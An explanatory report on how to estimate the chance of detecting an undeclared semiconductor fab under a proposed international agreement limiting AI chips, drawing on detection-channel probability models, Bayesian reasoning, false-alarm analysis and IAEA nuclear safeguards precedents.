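# Estimating the probability of detecting an undeclared chip fab

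## What counts as a hidden chip fab, and as detecting one

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would hold back advanced artificial intelligence by limiting and tracking the specialised chips used to train it. Parties to such an agreement would have to report their fabs. An undeclared fab is one that a party was required to report but did not. Its detection probability is the chance that someone finds it within a stated time, to a stated standard of certainty.

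Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that probability, and no agreement of this kind is in force, so there are no violations to count. An estimate has to combine measurements of real fabs, rates borrowed from other fields (chiefly the search for secret nuclear plants), and assumptions. Each number needs a label showing which of these it is.

### How a fab makes chips

The raw material is a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes a cycle that the fab repeats many times on each wafer. Deposition machines lay down a thin layer of material, and the fab adds a light-sensitive coating on top. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto the coating, and developing the coating leaves gaps in the shape of the circuit. Etching removes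 the material under the gaps. Cleaning strips off the coating and any contamination. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or grind the surface flat with a chemical slurry. Hundreds of these steps build first the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and then the metal wiring between them.

Finished wafers usually go to a different plant, where machines cut them into individual chips, test each one, seal the good ones in protective packages and test them again at extreme temperatures and voltages. An AI chip also needs memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory in one package, and only three companies make that memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A state that hid a processor fab would also have to hide memory and packaging plants, or find suppliers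 willing to keep quiet.

Three terms describe what a fab can do. The process node is the generation of technology it uses, named in nanometres. A 7 nm process is newer than a 28 nm one and packs more transistors into the same area. The number no longer matches the size of features on the chip, so Grunewald and Phenicie advise reading it as a generation, like 4G or 5G. Wafer starts per month, the usual measure of a fab's size, is the number of wafers it begins processing each month. Yield is the share of the chips on a wafer that work.

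Yield can outweigh the other two. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reports from 2022 that put the yield of Samsung's first 3 nm process at 10–20% when mass production began, and that of its rival TSMC at 60–80%. If a wafer had room for 60 large chips, to take an illustrative figure, it would produce 6 to 12 good chips at Samsung's reported yields and 36 to 48 at TSMC's. An outsider who knew a fab's exact wafer starts could still be wrong about its output by a factor of eight.

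### Why an agreement on AI chips has to reach the fabs

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors can enforce these limits only on chips they know about, so the plan is to find the chips that already exist and track every new one from the factory.

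Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new chips enter the monitored system, the search for hidden data centres has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts, because those data centres cannot get new chips afterwards. If a hidden fab is supplying them, the search has to continue indefinitely. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty article, favours tighter restrictions on chip-making equipment than on chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can go on producing for many.

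A state may not be able to build such a fab at all. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to stay true for some years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also judge that a covert chip supply chain looks very difficult to build, and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to expose one. The scale of a modern fab supports these views. Grunewald and Phenicie, using figures Intel published in 2023, estimate that building one takes about three years, $10 billion and 6,000 construction workers.

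But these are expert judgements without a calculation behind them, and they depend heavily on the word "frontier". An agreement that bans training at 10^24 operations also covers training below the frontier, so chips well short of the best could still be used to break it. The computing needed for a given capability has also been falling, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use, which compounds to roughly 240 over five years. Their draft would restrict research partly to slow this trend. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs become feasible as the relevant quantity of computing shrinks, but add that hidden data centres would become the weak point sooner because they are smaller than any fab. That ranking is fair, though a secret fab's chips have to run somewhere, so a state that builds one has to hide a data centre as well.

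### Three routes to secret production

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the ways a state might make AI chips in secret and countermeasures for each.

- The state reports its fab and machines truthfully and under-reports what they produce. Baker's countermeasures are instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and permanent monitoring of the shipments that leave the site.
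- The state puts undeclared machines into a declared fab. Inspectors would look for equipment missing from the list and compare the building with its declared design, which could expose a secret room.
- The state builds a fab and does not declare it. Baker proposes satellites and other intelligence tools to look for construction, monitoring of what fab suppliers sell, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect place at the request of another party.

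Inspectors know where a declared fab is, so their task is to estimate how many chips it can make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that floor area or the number of lithography machines would put an upper limit on possible output. If a fab is undeclared, inspectors must find it before they can make such an estimate. From here on, "detection probability" means only the probability of finding an undeclared fab.

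A fab is undeclared if someone had a duty to report it and didn't, even if it is in plain sight. For example, a fab beside a motorway that is registered as a battery plant is undeclared. A secret fab in a country that never joined the agreement doesn't count, because nobody there had a duty to report it. Many cases depend on which fabs the reporting rule covers. Baker's scheme covers cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, and under a rule that narrow a 28 nm fab could operate legally without being declared.

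### Five channels and three kinds of watcher

Evidence of a hidden fab can come through five channels. Imagery is visible-light or infrared pictures, taken from satellites or aircraft, of the building, its construction and its heat. Utilities are the electricity and water the plant uses, as shown in supply records or network measurements. Emissions are the gases, waste water and other traces the process releases. Procurement is the orders, customs entries and payments for machines, parts and materials. Human sources are people who know something about the fab, such as employees, contractors, neighbours, defectors and spies.

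Other lists categorise detection methods differently. Scher and Thiergart treat intercepted communications as a separate method, but an intercepted purchase order can count as procurement evidence and an intercepted conversation as a human source. Koopmanschap and Barten, who sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, leave chemical emissions out of their list of measures for finding hidden capacity. They had data centres in mind, and a data centre does not use the specialised chemicals and gases that a fab does.

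The channels lead to detection only if someone is monitoring them. National intelligence agencies have the widest reach, since they can use spies, intercepts and high-resolution satellites without anyone's permission, but they choose what to share. An inspectorate is an international body with a legal right of access, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its weakness is that it may not know where to inspect. Baker concludes that the IAEA learns of suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national agencies.

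Open-source analysts, including journalists, think tanks and academics, work from commercial satellite images and public records. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation that linked three chip plants in Shenzhen to Huawei through satellite images, visits to the area and people familiar with the matter. Such analysts can also take control of when a site is disclosed. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* describes how private organisations, rather than leaders in Beijing or Washington, decided when to reveal Chinese missile sites.

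Sources disagree about how much to trust the remote methods. Scher and Thiergart rate satellite imagery, human intelligence and general intelligence gathering against unregistered chip plants as highly feasible within a year. Their rating concerns whether a government could set up the method, not how often it would succeed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. However, that paper is about checking large-scale use of AI chips, and a fab under construction may be more visible to satellites.

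### Suspicion, location and confirmation

"Detecting" a hidden fab can mean suspecting it, locating it or confirming it. Suspicion means having reason to believe that a hidden fab exists, perhaps without knowing where. For example, a batch of lithography machines might leave the supplier and never reach a declared fab. Location means identifying a particular site. Confirmation means having evidence about that site strong enough for a government or an inspectorate to make an accusation and act on it. These can happen in a different order, since an analyst may notice an odd building before anyone suspects a programme.

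The Shenzhen plants show that a fab's location can be known well before who is behind it or what it makes. Anyone with commercial satellite images could see the factories being built, but linking them to Huawei and to advanced chips required information from people with knowledge of the plants.

Confirmation is the hardest of the three to reach, and nuclear inspectors have long struggled with it. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, Baker writes, evidence about secret sites is typically only suggestive. A state can dismiss a foreign tip as disinformation and offer an innocent explanation for a satellite image. The agency can request a special inspection, but in practice it does so only when it already has credible evidence of a violation, even though it often needs the inspection to get that evidence. Requests for documents have sometimes worked better. Syria told the agency that certain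 material was for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, made access to suspect sites politically easier. The chance of confirming a hidden fab would likewise depend on the treaty's inspection rights as well as the quality of the sensors.

The probability of detecting a fab can depend heavily on which degree of detection is meant. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden fab has a 90% chance of arousing suspicion, a suspected fab has an 80% chance of being located, and a located fab has a 70% chance of being confirmed. The chance of confirmation is then the product of the three, about 50%. The fab could correctly be called 90% or 50% detectable, depending on whether detection means suspicion or confirmation. A high chance of suspicion also means little on its own, because a watcher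 who suspected every large industrial building would never miss a fab.

The answer also depends on when detection happens. Wasil and colleagues ask that warning be both early and reliable, where early means before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Confirmation after six years of production may serve justice, but it fails that test. The answer depends on who is watching too, since an intelligence agency may be sure of a site that the inspectorate has never heard of. An estimate that a hidden fab has a 70% chance of detection therefore can't be checked or compared with another estimate unless it specifies the degree of detection, the time limit and the watcher.

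### Three example fabs

Detection also depends on the fab, so the estimates that follow use three hypothetical ones. Their sizes and nodes are assumptions.

| Example fab | Process node | Wafer starts per month | Wafer starts per year at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 7 nm | 7 nm | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| Small 7 nm | 7 nm | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| Small 28 nm | 28 nm | 2,000 | 24,000 |

The two 7 nm fabs differ only in size, and the two small fabs differ only in technology, so a gap between the estimates in either pair has one cause. A state cut off from the best equipment could realistically aim for 7 nm. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reached volume production in that class in 2023, five years after TSMC, though with foreign-made machines. Transistors at 28 nm are flat. Intel moved to raised, fin-shaped transistors at 22 nm and other makers did so at 16 or 14 nm, and Grunewald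 and Phenicie call these newer designs substantially harder to manufacture. A 28 nm fab makes weaker chips, but the set includes one because a state that could not manage 7 nm in secret might still manage 28 nm.

The watch on each fab lasts five years from the start of construction. If construction takes three years, the figure Intel gives for a modern fab, the watch covers about two years of production. In that time the large fab could start at most 480,000 wafers and each small one 48,000, though the actual numbers would be lower because new fabs take time to reach full load. A small plant might also be built faster than a $10 billion one, which would give it more time to produce within the five years and give watchers less time to detect it during construction.

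## How separate signals combine into one probability

### One channel

A channel finds a hidden fab only if a watcher observes some trace of it and then recognises what the trace means. Its detection probability, p, is therefore the product of two chances:

p = (chance that a watcher observes the trace) × (chance that the watcher recognises it, once observed)

If satellites have a 95% chance of photographing a site during construction, and analysts who see the pictures have a 30% chance of marking it as a possible fab, then p, the probability that both happen, is about 0.29. Both inputs are assumptions, but with these values better analysis could more than triple p, while better satellite coverage could raise it to 0.30 at most.

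Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, that Joshua Clymer built to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every known data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size. Satellites photograph small buildings as easily as large ones, so the classifier probably failed to recognise the small data centres because they use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. But four sites are a small sample, and a classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

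### Several channels over several years

Channels are independent if the success or failure of one tells a watcher nothing about the others. In that case the fab escapes only if every channel fails, and the chance of that is the product of the separate chances of failure:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If five independent channels each have a detection probability of 0.30, the probability that all of them fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The probability P of at least one genuine signal is therefore about 0.83. Such a signal may justify no more than suspicion, and locating and confirming the fab can take a good deal more evidence.

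A detection rate, written λ (lambda), brings time into the calculation. At a rate of 0.07 a year, a channel has roughly a 7% chance of finding a still-hidden fab in the coming year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that the fab remains hidden shrinks by the same proportion every year and is e^(−λT) after T years, where e is about 2.718. For independent channels these chances multiply, so the rates add:

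P(T) = 1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)T)

A channel with a 30% chance of detecting a fab within five years has a detection rate of about 0.071 a year, and five such channels have a combined rate of about 0.357. The probability of detection is then 30% after one year, 51% after two, 66% after three and 83% after five. If construction takes three years, about a third of such fabs would start production undetected.

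Detection rates change over a fab's life, so the exponent becomes the sum of each rate multiplied by the years it applies. Suppose imagery has a rate of 0.10 during three years of construction, when cranes and open pits are visible, and 0.02 during two years of operation. The sum is 0.34, and the five-year probability for imagery is about 0.29.

Search theory, which was developed to hunt submarines in the Second World War, uses the same curve. The exponent is the area swept divided by the area in which the target could be. Searchers who sweep at random over a total area equal to the whole region find the target 63% of the time, because they cover some ground more than once. Doubling the effort raises this to 86%. A search that never repeated itself would do better. The constant-rate formula therefore suits watchers who come across evidence haphazardly, and may understate what a systematic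 survey of candidate sites can achieve.

The formula also appears in nuclear risk analysis, where λ can mean something else. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, estimate the expected number of secret weapons attempts that escape detection in a decade. When that number is 0.40, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.40), or 0.33. Their λ is the rate at which states make attempts, so it can't be used as a detection rate for fabs. They also warn that the formula assumes independent events, while real decisions to build a bomb are not independent.

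### Shared causes

The assumption that the channels are independent is the most doubtful one in the calculation for fabs as well. The formula overstates the probability of detection when something weakens several channels at once. This would happen, for example, if half of all states that build hidden fabs were careless and half were very good at secrecy, and this affected all five channels equally.

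| Type of state | Each channel | Five channels together |
|---|---|---|
| Careless (half of cases) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Secretive (half of cases) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Each channel still finds 30% of hidden fabs on average, but the combined probability of detection falls from 0.83 to about 0.60. This is because several channels often detect a careless state's fab, when one would have been enough, while all of them usually miss a secretive state's fab.

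More time also helps less than the independent formula implies. If the five channels find nothing in five years, any undetected fab is 98% likely to be the secretive type. Another five years of the same watching would have only a 24% chance of finding it, whereas the independent formula predicts 83% again. Adding a sixth channel with the same weakness raises P from 0.60 to 0.63. Adding one that finds 30% of fabs regardless of the state's secrecy raises it to 0.72. A watcher with money for one more channel should therefore consider how well it detects well-hidden fabs, even if its average performance is unimpressive.

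Grid data provide a measured example of the same effect. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) tests a program that looks for the rhythm of AI computing in grid operators' routine measurements. The test contained 102 short time windows with AI activity, in 13 clusters averaging about eight windows each. The program flagged 52% of the windows. If the detections had been independent, it would have missed a cluster of eight less than 1% of the time and found nearly all 13 clusters, but it found five. The two counts may use somewhat different criteria, but a gap that large suggests that the detections were concentrated in the same clusters.

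A hidden facility's small size can weaken several signals at once. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, and that their cooling equipment and power use are harder to distinguish from those of ordinary buildings. Obscurity can have a similar effect. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public information, acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that news, rumours and existing databases will all miss some sites. These sources may all depend on somebody having talked about the site in public, even though they look separate to a researcher.

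Deception could also become a shared cause. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will fill the information environment with disinformation and noise, and that this makes human sources more important. If so, human sources would be valuable to a fab search partly because the noise affects them less than it affects channels that rely on public records or intercepted messages. This is a forecast, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

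An analyst can remove some of the dependence between signals by calculating P separately for each kind of fab. The estimates for the three example fabs do this for size and technology, because an estimate for a small fab already allows for all its signals being weak. Secrecy is harder to handle because nobody knows in advance how well a particular state will hide a fab. The best available method is to calculate P for good and bad secrecy and average the results, as in the table. Nuclear analysts use Bayesian networks to do the same for many linked causes.

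### When one channel directs another

A lead from one channel can also make detection through another more likely. Satellites photograph far more buildings than analysts can study, so a tip that narrows the search to one industrial district may greatly improve the chance of recognizing a fab. If someone monitoring suppliers' sales, as Baker proposes, found a sale that no declared fab could explain, image analysts would have a reason to look harder and perhaps a place to start.

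Suppose procurement data produce a tip about 30% of hidden fabs, and imagery analysts locate 80% of the fabs with a tip and 30% of those without one. They then locate 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.45 of all hidden fabs, compared with 0.30 if they work alone. The chance that both channels point to the fab rises from 0.09 to 0.24. The chance that at least one channel produces a signal stays at 0.51, because tips help analysts only with fabs that procurement has already flagged. The formula for independent channels gives only this last probability, so it leaves out the gains in location and confirmation.

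Open-source researchers already use one signal to decide where to look for others. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI finds candidate data centres in public sources and earlier research, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. But an analyst who has heard that a building may be a fab is more likely to see one in the images, even if the building is something else. The tip and the images are then no longer separate evidence, and an analyst who counts them as separate will be too confident.

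### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The calculation so far gives the probability that watchers would find a hidden fab if one existed. A government usually has some evidence and wants to know the probability that a fab exists given that evidence. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, and it is simplest when written in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.25, or one to four.

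odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the fab exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is no fab. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of a fab unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together if the pieces are independent both when there is a fab and when there isn't.

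The grid program is a convenient example, although it looks for data centres rather than fabs. It flagged 52.0% of the windows with AI activity and 20.8% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. An analyst who thought there was a 20% chance of AI activity in a window should raise this to about 38% after a flag. Without a flag, the ratio is 0.48 divided by 0.792, about 0.6, and the probability drops to 13%. One result from this program therefore shouldn't change an estimate very much.

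The value of a clue also depends on how common it is among similar buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. If every 10-megawatt data centre has one, a cooling tower on a small building has a likelihood ratio of about 33 (1 divided by 0.03) in favour of a data centre, while one on a large building has a ratio of only about 2.3. A large fab would be among the large buildings. The survey also left out factories, the buildings a fab most resembles. If cooling towers are common on factories, the clue is even weaker.

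### What finding nothing proves

Finding nothing is also evidence. If there is no fab, watchers will almost certainly find nothing, setting false alarms aside for now. If there is one, they find nothing with probability 1 − P. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is therefore about 1 − P.

Take a state with a 20% chance of having a hidden fab, and a monitoring system with a P of 0.80. The odds before monitoring are 0.25. Multiplying by 0.20 gives odds of 0.05, which is a probability of about 0.05. Five quiet years have reduced the chance of a hidden fab from one in five to about one in twenty. The result depends on the starting probability as much as on the monitoring:

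| Probability before monitoring | After silence, P = 0.50 | After silence, P = 0.80 | After silence, P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% |

Two governments can receive the same clean report and still disagree about the chance of cheating, because they started with different estimates. If the probability of detection, P, is 0.80, a clean report lowers a 5% estimate to 1% and a 50% estimate to 17%. Errors in P also matter. A government that starts at 20% and uses a P of 0.83, which assumes the signals are independent, will conclude that a 4% chance remains. If shared causes have reduced the true P to 0.60, the remaining chance is 9%.

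Unless P is 1, the probability never reaches zero, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of the 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley says that neither number came from a technical expert and that both were political judgements about tolerable uncertainty. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Science still sets limits on the argument, because the sensitivity and false-alarm rates of instruments can be measured.

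### False alarms

Hidden fabs are rare and buildings that resemble them are common, so most alarms are false even with a good test. Suppose a country has 2,000 industrial sites that could conceivably be fabs, and one of them is. A test based on satellite images flags 80% of real fabs and 2% of innocent sites. It will flag about 40 innocent sites and probably the fab too, so each flagged site has only about a 2% chance of being the fab.

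Suppose a second test, based on electricity use, flags 50% of fabs and 1% of innocent sites, and its errors are independent of the image test's. On average, it would flag 0.4 of the 40 innocent sites that the image test flagged. The chance that both tests flag the fab is 0.8 × 0.5, also 0.4. So a site that both tests flag has about a 50% chance of being a fab. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1,999 by the likelihood ratios of 40 and 50 gives the same answer, almost exactly 1 to 1.

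Requiring both flags increases certainty but lowers the chance of flagging the hidden fab from 80% to 40%. A watcher who acts on either flag catches 90% of fabs but also flags about 60 innocent sites. The formula for combining channels has the same weakness. If five channels each raise false alarms at 2% of innocent sites, together they flag nearly 10%, or about 190 of the 2,000.

The example rests on two assumptions that favor the watcher. The first is that a hidden fab exists. If the chance of that is 20%, a site flagged by both tests has about a 17% chance of being the fab. The second is that the tests' errors are independent. A display-panel factory might look like a fab from above and also use power like one. If the electricity test wrongly flags 20% of the innocent sites that the image test flagged, eight innocent sites are flagged by both, and only about 5% of the sites flagged by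 both are fabs.

A search for smaller targets has more candidates to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, a survey would falsely flag at most about 27 of those above 10 megawatts and 200 to 600 of those above 0.1 megawatts.

Frequent testing also creates false alarms. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a system that tests 100,000 sensor channels every second. Limiting false alerts to one every ten days would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 86 billion per test, and a threshold that strict can hide faults that develop slowly. The paper recommends accumulating evidence in stages instead.

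Fab monitoring involves far fewer tests but has the same problem. Monthly images of 2,000 sites over five years make 120,000 tests, and a 2% error rate would produce 2,400 false flags. If the errors were independent, about 70% of innocent sites would receive at least one flag. If the same 40 odd-looking factories caused the errors every month, the dependence would help analysts, who could investigate those 40 sites once.

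### What inspection adds

Inspectors can confirm whether a flagged site is a fab, because a fab's equipment is hard to mistake from inside the building. Inspection also removes the need to require two flags. If inspectors could visit all 41 or so sites that the image test flags, and always recognised a fab, they would find the hidden one 80% of the time, compared with 40% when both flags are required.

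A treaty would probably limit the number of visits. Three visits a year for five years would cover 15 of the 41 sites, and seven a year would cover 35. If inspectors chose sites at random, the chance of finding the fab would be about 29% with three visits a year and 68% with seven. If they first visited the sites that the electricity test had also flagged, the chances would be about 54% and 74%. So a weak test is more useful for deciding which sites to visit first than for ruling sites out.

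These figures assume that inspectors may visit a site that is probably innocent. If a treaty allowed visits only on strong evidence against a particular site, inspectors would have to wait for something like the double flag and would have only a 40% chance of detecting the fab. Governments may still prefer such a rule, since every visit to an innocent factory reveals something about it. Daley notes that in 1963 inspections offered both assurance and an opportunity for espionage. Under a chip agreement, most of the 41 factories would belong to companies with trade secrets and no connection to any violation. The possibility of a visit may also discourage a state from building the fab at all, an effect that nuclear analysts study with inspection games.

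### Where the inputs come from

The worked examples for fabs use invented values for p, λ and the false-alarm rates. No measurements exist for most channels, and verbal judgements are a poor substitute. For example, Scher and Thiergart's view that a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build could fit a detection probability P of 0.70 or 0.99. If the starting probability of a hidden fab is 20% and no signal is detected, it falls to 7% with the first value and 0.2% with the second.

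Structured expert judgement is a more careful way to get numbers from people. A facilitator asks several specialists the same precise question, such as how many of 100 hidden 7 nm fabs an employee would expose within five years. Each specialist works alone and gives a best guess and a range. Experts commonly give ranges that are too narrow, so in the method of Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, they also answer test questions to which the facilitator already knows the answers. Those whose ranges prove reliable get more weight in the final estimate. For hidden fabs, the test questions would have to come from neighbouring subjects such as secret nuclear plants, and a person who is well calibrated on centrifuges may not be on chip factories. The people who know most work inside intelligence agencies and can't publish the records behind their answers.

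Some published models show how much depends on such judgements. Allison and Herzog say that several of their parameters rest on plausibility rather than precedent. They assume at least a 10% chance of detecting a secret nuclear programme, and report that raising this minimum to 15% halves the risk in their fastest-moving scenarios. That is hard to reconcile with their own equation, in which the change reduces the risk by about 6%. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team members had different intuitions about secret AI projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. A reader's comment quotes its estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before a deal.

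Testing analysts on known sites can replace some of the guesswork. In a country where every fab is public, analysts who haven't seen the list could try to find the fabs from images alone or customs data alone. The share they find is a measured detection probability p for that channel. It is probably too high for a hidden fab, since no one was trying to conceal the listed ones, but it sets a useful upper limit. The most valuable result may be how often the channels miss the same fabs.

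Astronomy shows how such tests can mislead. In *On the completeness and reliability of visual source extraction* (2025), an astronomer searched by eye through 8,500 blocks of telescope data containing 4,232 artificial sources planted by a procedure. He notes that he knew roughly how many sources to expect and could claim at most one per block, neither of which is true of a real search. An analyst in a fab exercise who knows that half the sites are fabs would have the same advantage.

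The choice of innocent cases matters just as much. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) examines a program that searches radio data for signs of alien technology. The program wrongly flagged one kind of interference 62.7% of the time when the interference was faint and 2.0% of the time when it was strong. It flagged two kinds of planted faint signal only 41% and 53% of the time. A flag at low strength was therefore slight evidence against a signal when the choice was between those signals and that interference. A fab-detection exercise that used only warehouses as innocent sites would produce a misleadingly low false-alarm rate, so it should also include display, solar-cell and chemical plants.

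Showing that a method has a low false-alarm rate takes many innocent sites. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports a satellite measurement of emissions from turbines at a site in Southaven and tests the method on 15 other cities. Only one of those cities showed a significant change, and it was a decrease, so the test produced no false signs of new emissions. But 15 cities are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, because a method with a true rate of 18% would produce no false alarms in 15 cities about 5% of the time. Supporting a rate of 2% with the same confidence would take about 150 innocent sites without a false alarm.

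Daley proposes that rival states jointly test monitoring systems before they settle their treaty positions. They would agree in advance on what a cheater might do, disclose who is funding the tests, let independent groups repeat the work, and publish confidence intervals while keeping sensitive methods secret. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas later used in the verification system of the nuclear test-ban treaty. That took two decades, and he argues that AI verification needs much shorter cycles.

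## How nuclear analysts model the detection of covert programmes

The search for secret nuclear plants is the closest precedent for a search for undeclared fabs. Nuclear inspectors can calculate their chance of noticing that a state has removed declared material. They can also estimate their chance of finding a hidden plant in several ways, but most of the inputs to these estimates are borrowed or assumed.

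### Detection goals for declared material

The IAEA's goals start with a "significant quantity" of material, which is roughly the amount with which the agency can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary gives seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. The time limits for detection in the 2001 edition are broadly in line with these estimates: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for material in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

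The goals also include a probability. The 2001 edition uses a 90% chance of detection as the "high" level and 20% as the "low" level, with a false-alarm probability of 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. Inspectors work backwards from the chosen level to the number of items they must check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of items in a store, D is the number a state would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the risk inspectors accept of missing the theft. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four of them to get a significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of picking at least one emptied container must check 44. They need 16 for a 50% chance and six for a 20% chance.

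These percentages cover only the chance of choosing an emptied container. The detection probability combines this with the chance that a measurement then identifies the container as empty, as in the formula for a single channel. Even for declared material, the agency cannot always meet its goals. Roberts says in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that it lacks the resources to meet its time limits at every facility.

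A chip agreement could copy this approach. Its significant quantity would be a number of H100-equivalents large enough to matter, and its conversion time would be the months a state needs to install the chips and train a model on them. Inspectors could then calculate how often to count the chips in a declared data centre.

### Why secret plants have no such goal

The sampling formula works because inspectors know N from the list the state has given them to check. A secret plant isn't on any list. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* (Listner, Canty and colleagues, IAEA *Symposium on International Safeguards*, 2014) explains why analysts long considered a detection probability for such plants impossible to estimate. A plant could be anywhere in the country, signs of a secret import could be anywhere in the world, and it is unclear which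 signs would reveal either one.

The IAEA plans instead to set targets for effort. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, the agency's presentations suggested that targets for undeclared activities would specify how often analysts carry out particular studies at headquarters and, where possible, how often inspectors visit sites. Such targets are easy to check, but they do not measure the probability of detection. An agency could review satellite images of a region four times a year, as planned, and never recognise an undeclared plant in them.

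The agency's conclusions are also qualitative. For a state with the strongest set of agreements, it can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use if it has found no indications of undeclared material or activities. The reassurance this gives depends on the detection probability P, for which the agency publishes no value.

Inspecting declared sites and searching for secret ones compete for money. Listner and colleagues point out that an agency with precise detection probabilities for declared sites and none for secret ones will struggle to justify how it divides its budget. It may favour the work it can measure. Baker found that the IAEA's original system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although states abandoned the programmes or others discovered them before they produced weapons. The IAEA (2018) research plan listed the ability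 to determine detection probabilities among its 15 highest priorities.

Fabs have the same problem, but part of it can be turned into a sampling problem, because a fab needs lithography machines, which are far easier to count than places where a fab might be. Suppose a treaty registered 1,000 machines and a hidden fab would need five of them (both numbers are assumptions). Inspectors who checked 370 registered machines at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. This would show that someone had diverted machines and might raise suspicion of a hidden fab, but it wouldn't show where the fab was. The inspections would also miss machines that the state built itself or never registered.

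### Listing the routes to a weapon

The IAEA can't search everywhere equally, so it tries to work out which routes a state could take and to watch the steps along them, which it calls acquisition path analysis. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps that would give a state one significant quantity of nuclear material in metal form. In an example from the 2022 glossary, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared facility, and turns it into metal at a secret location. The analysis covers what is technically possible, not what a state intends. By the end of 2022 the agency had used it to draw up safeguards approaches for 133 states, according to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

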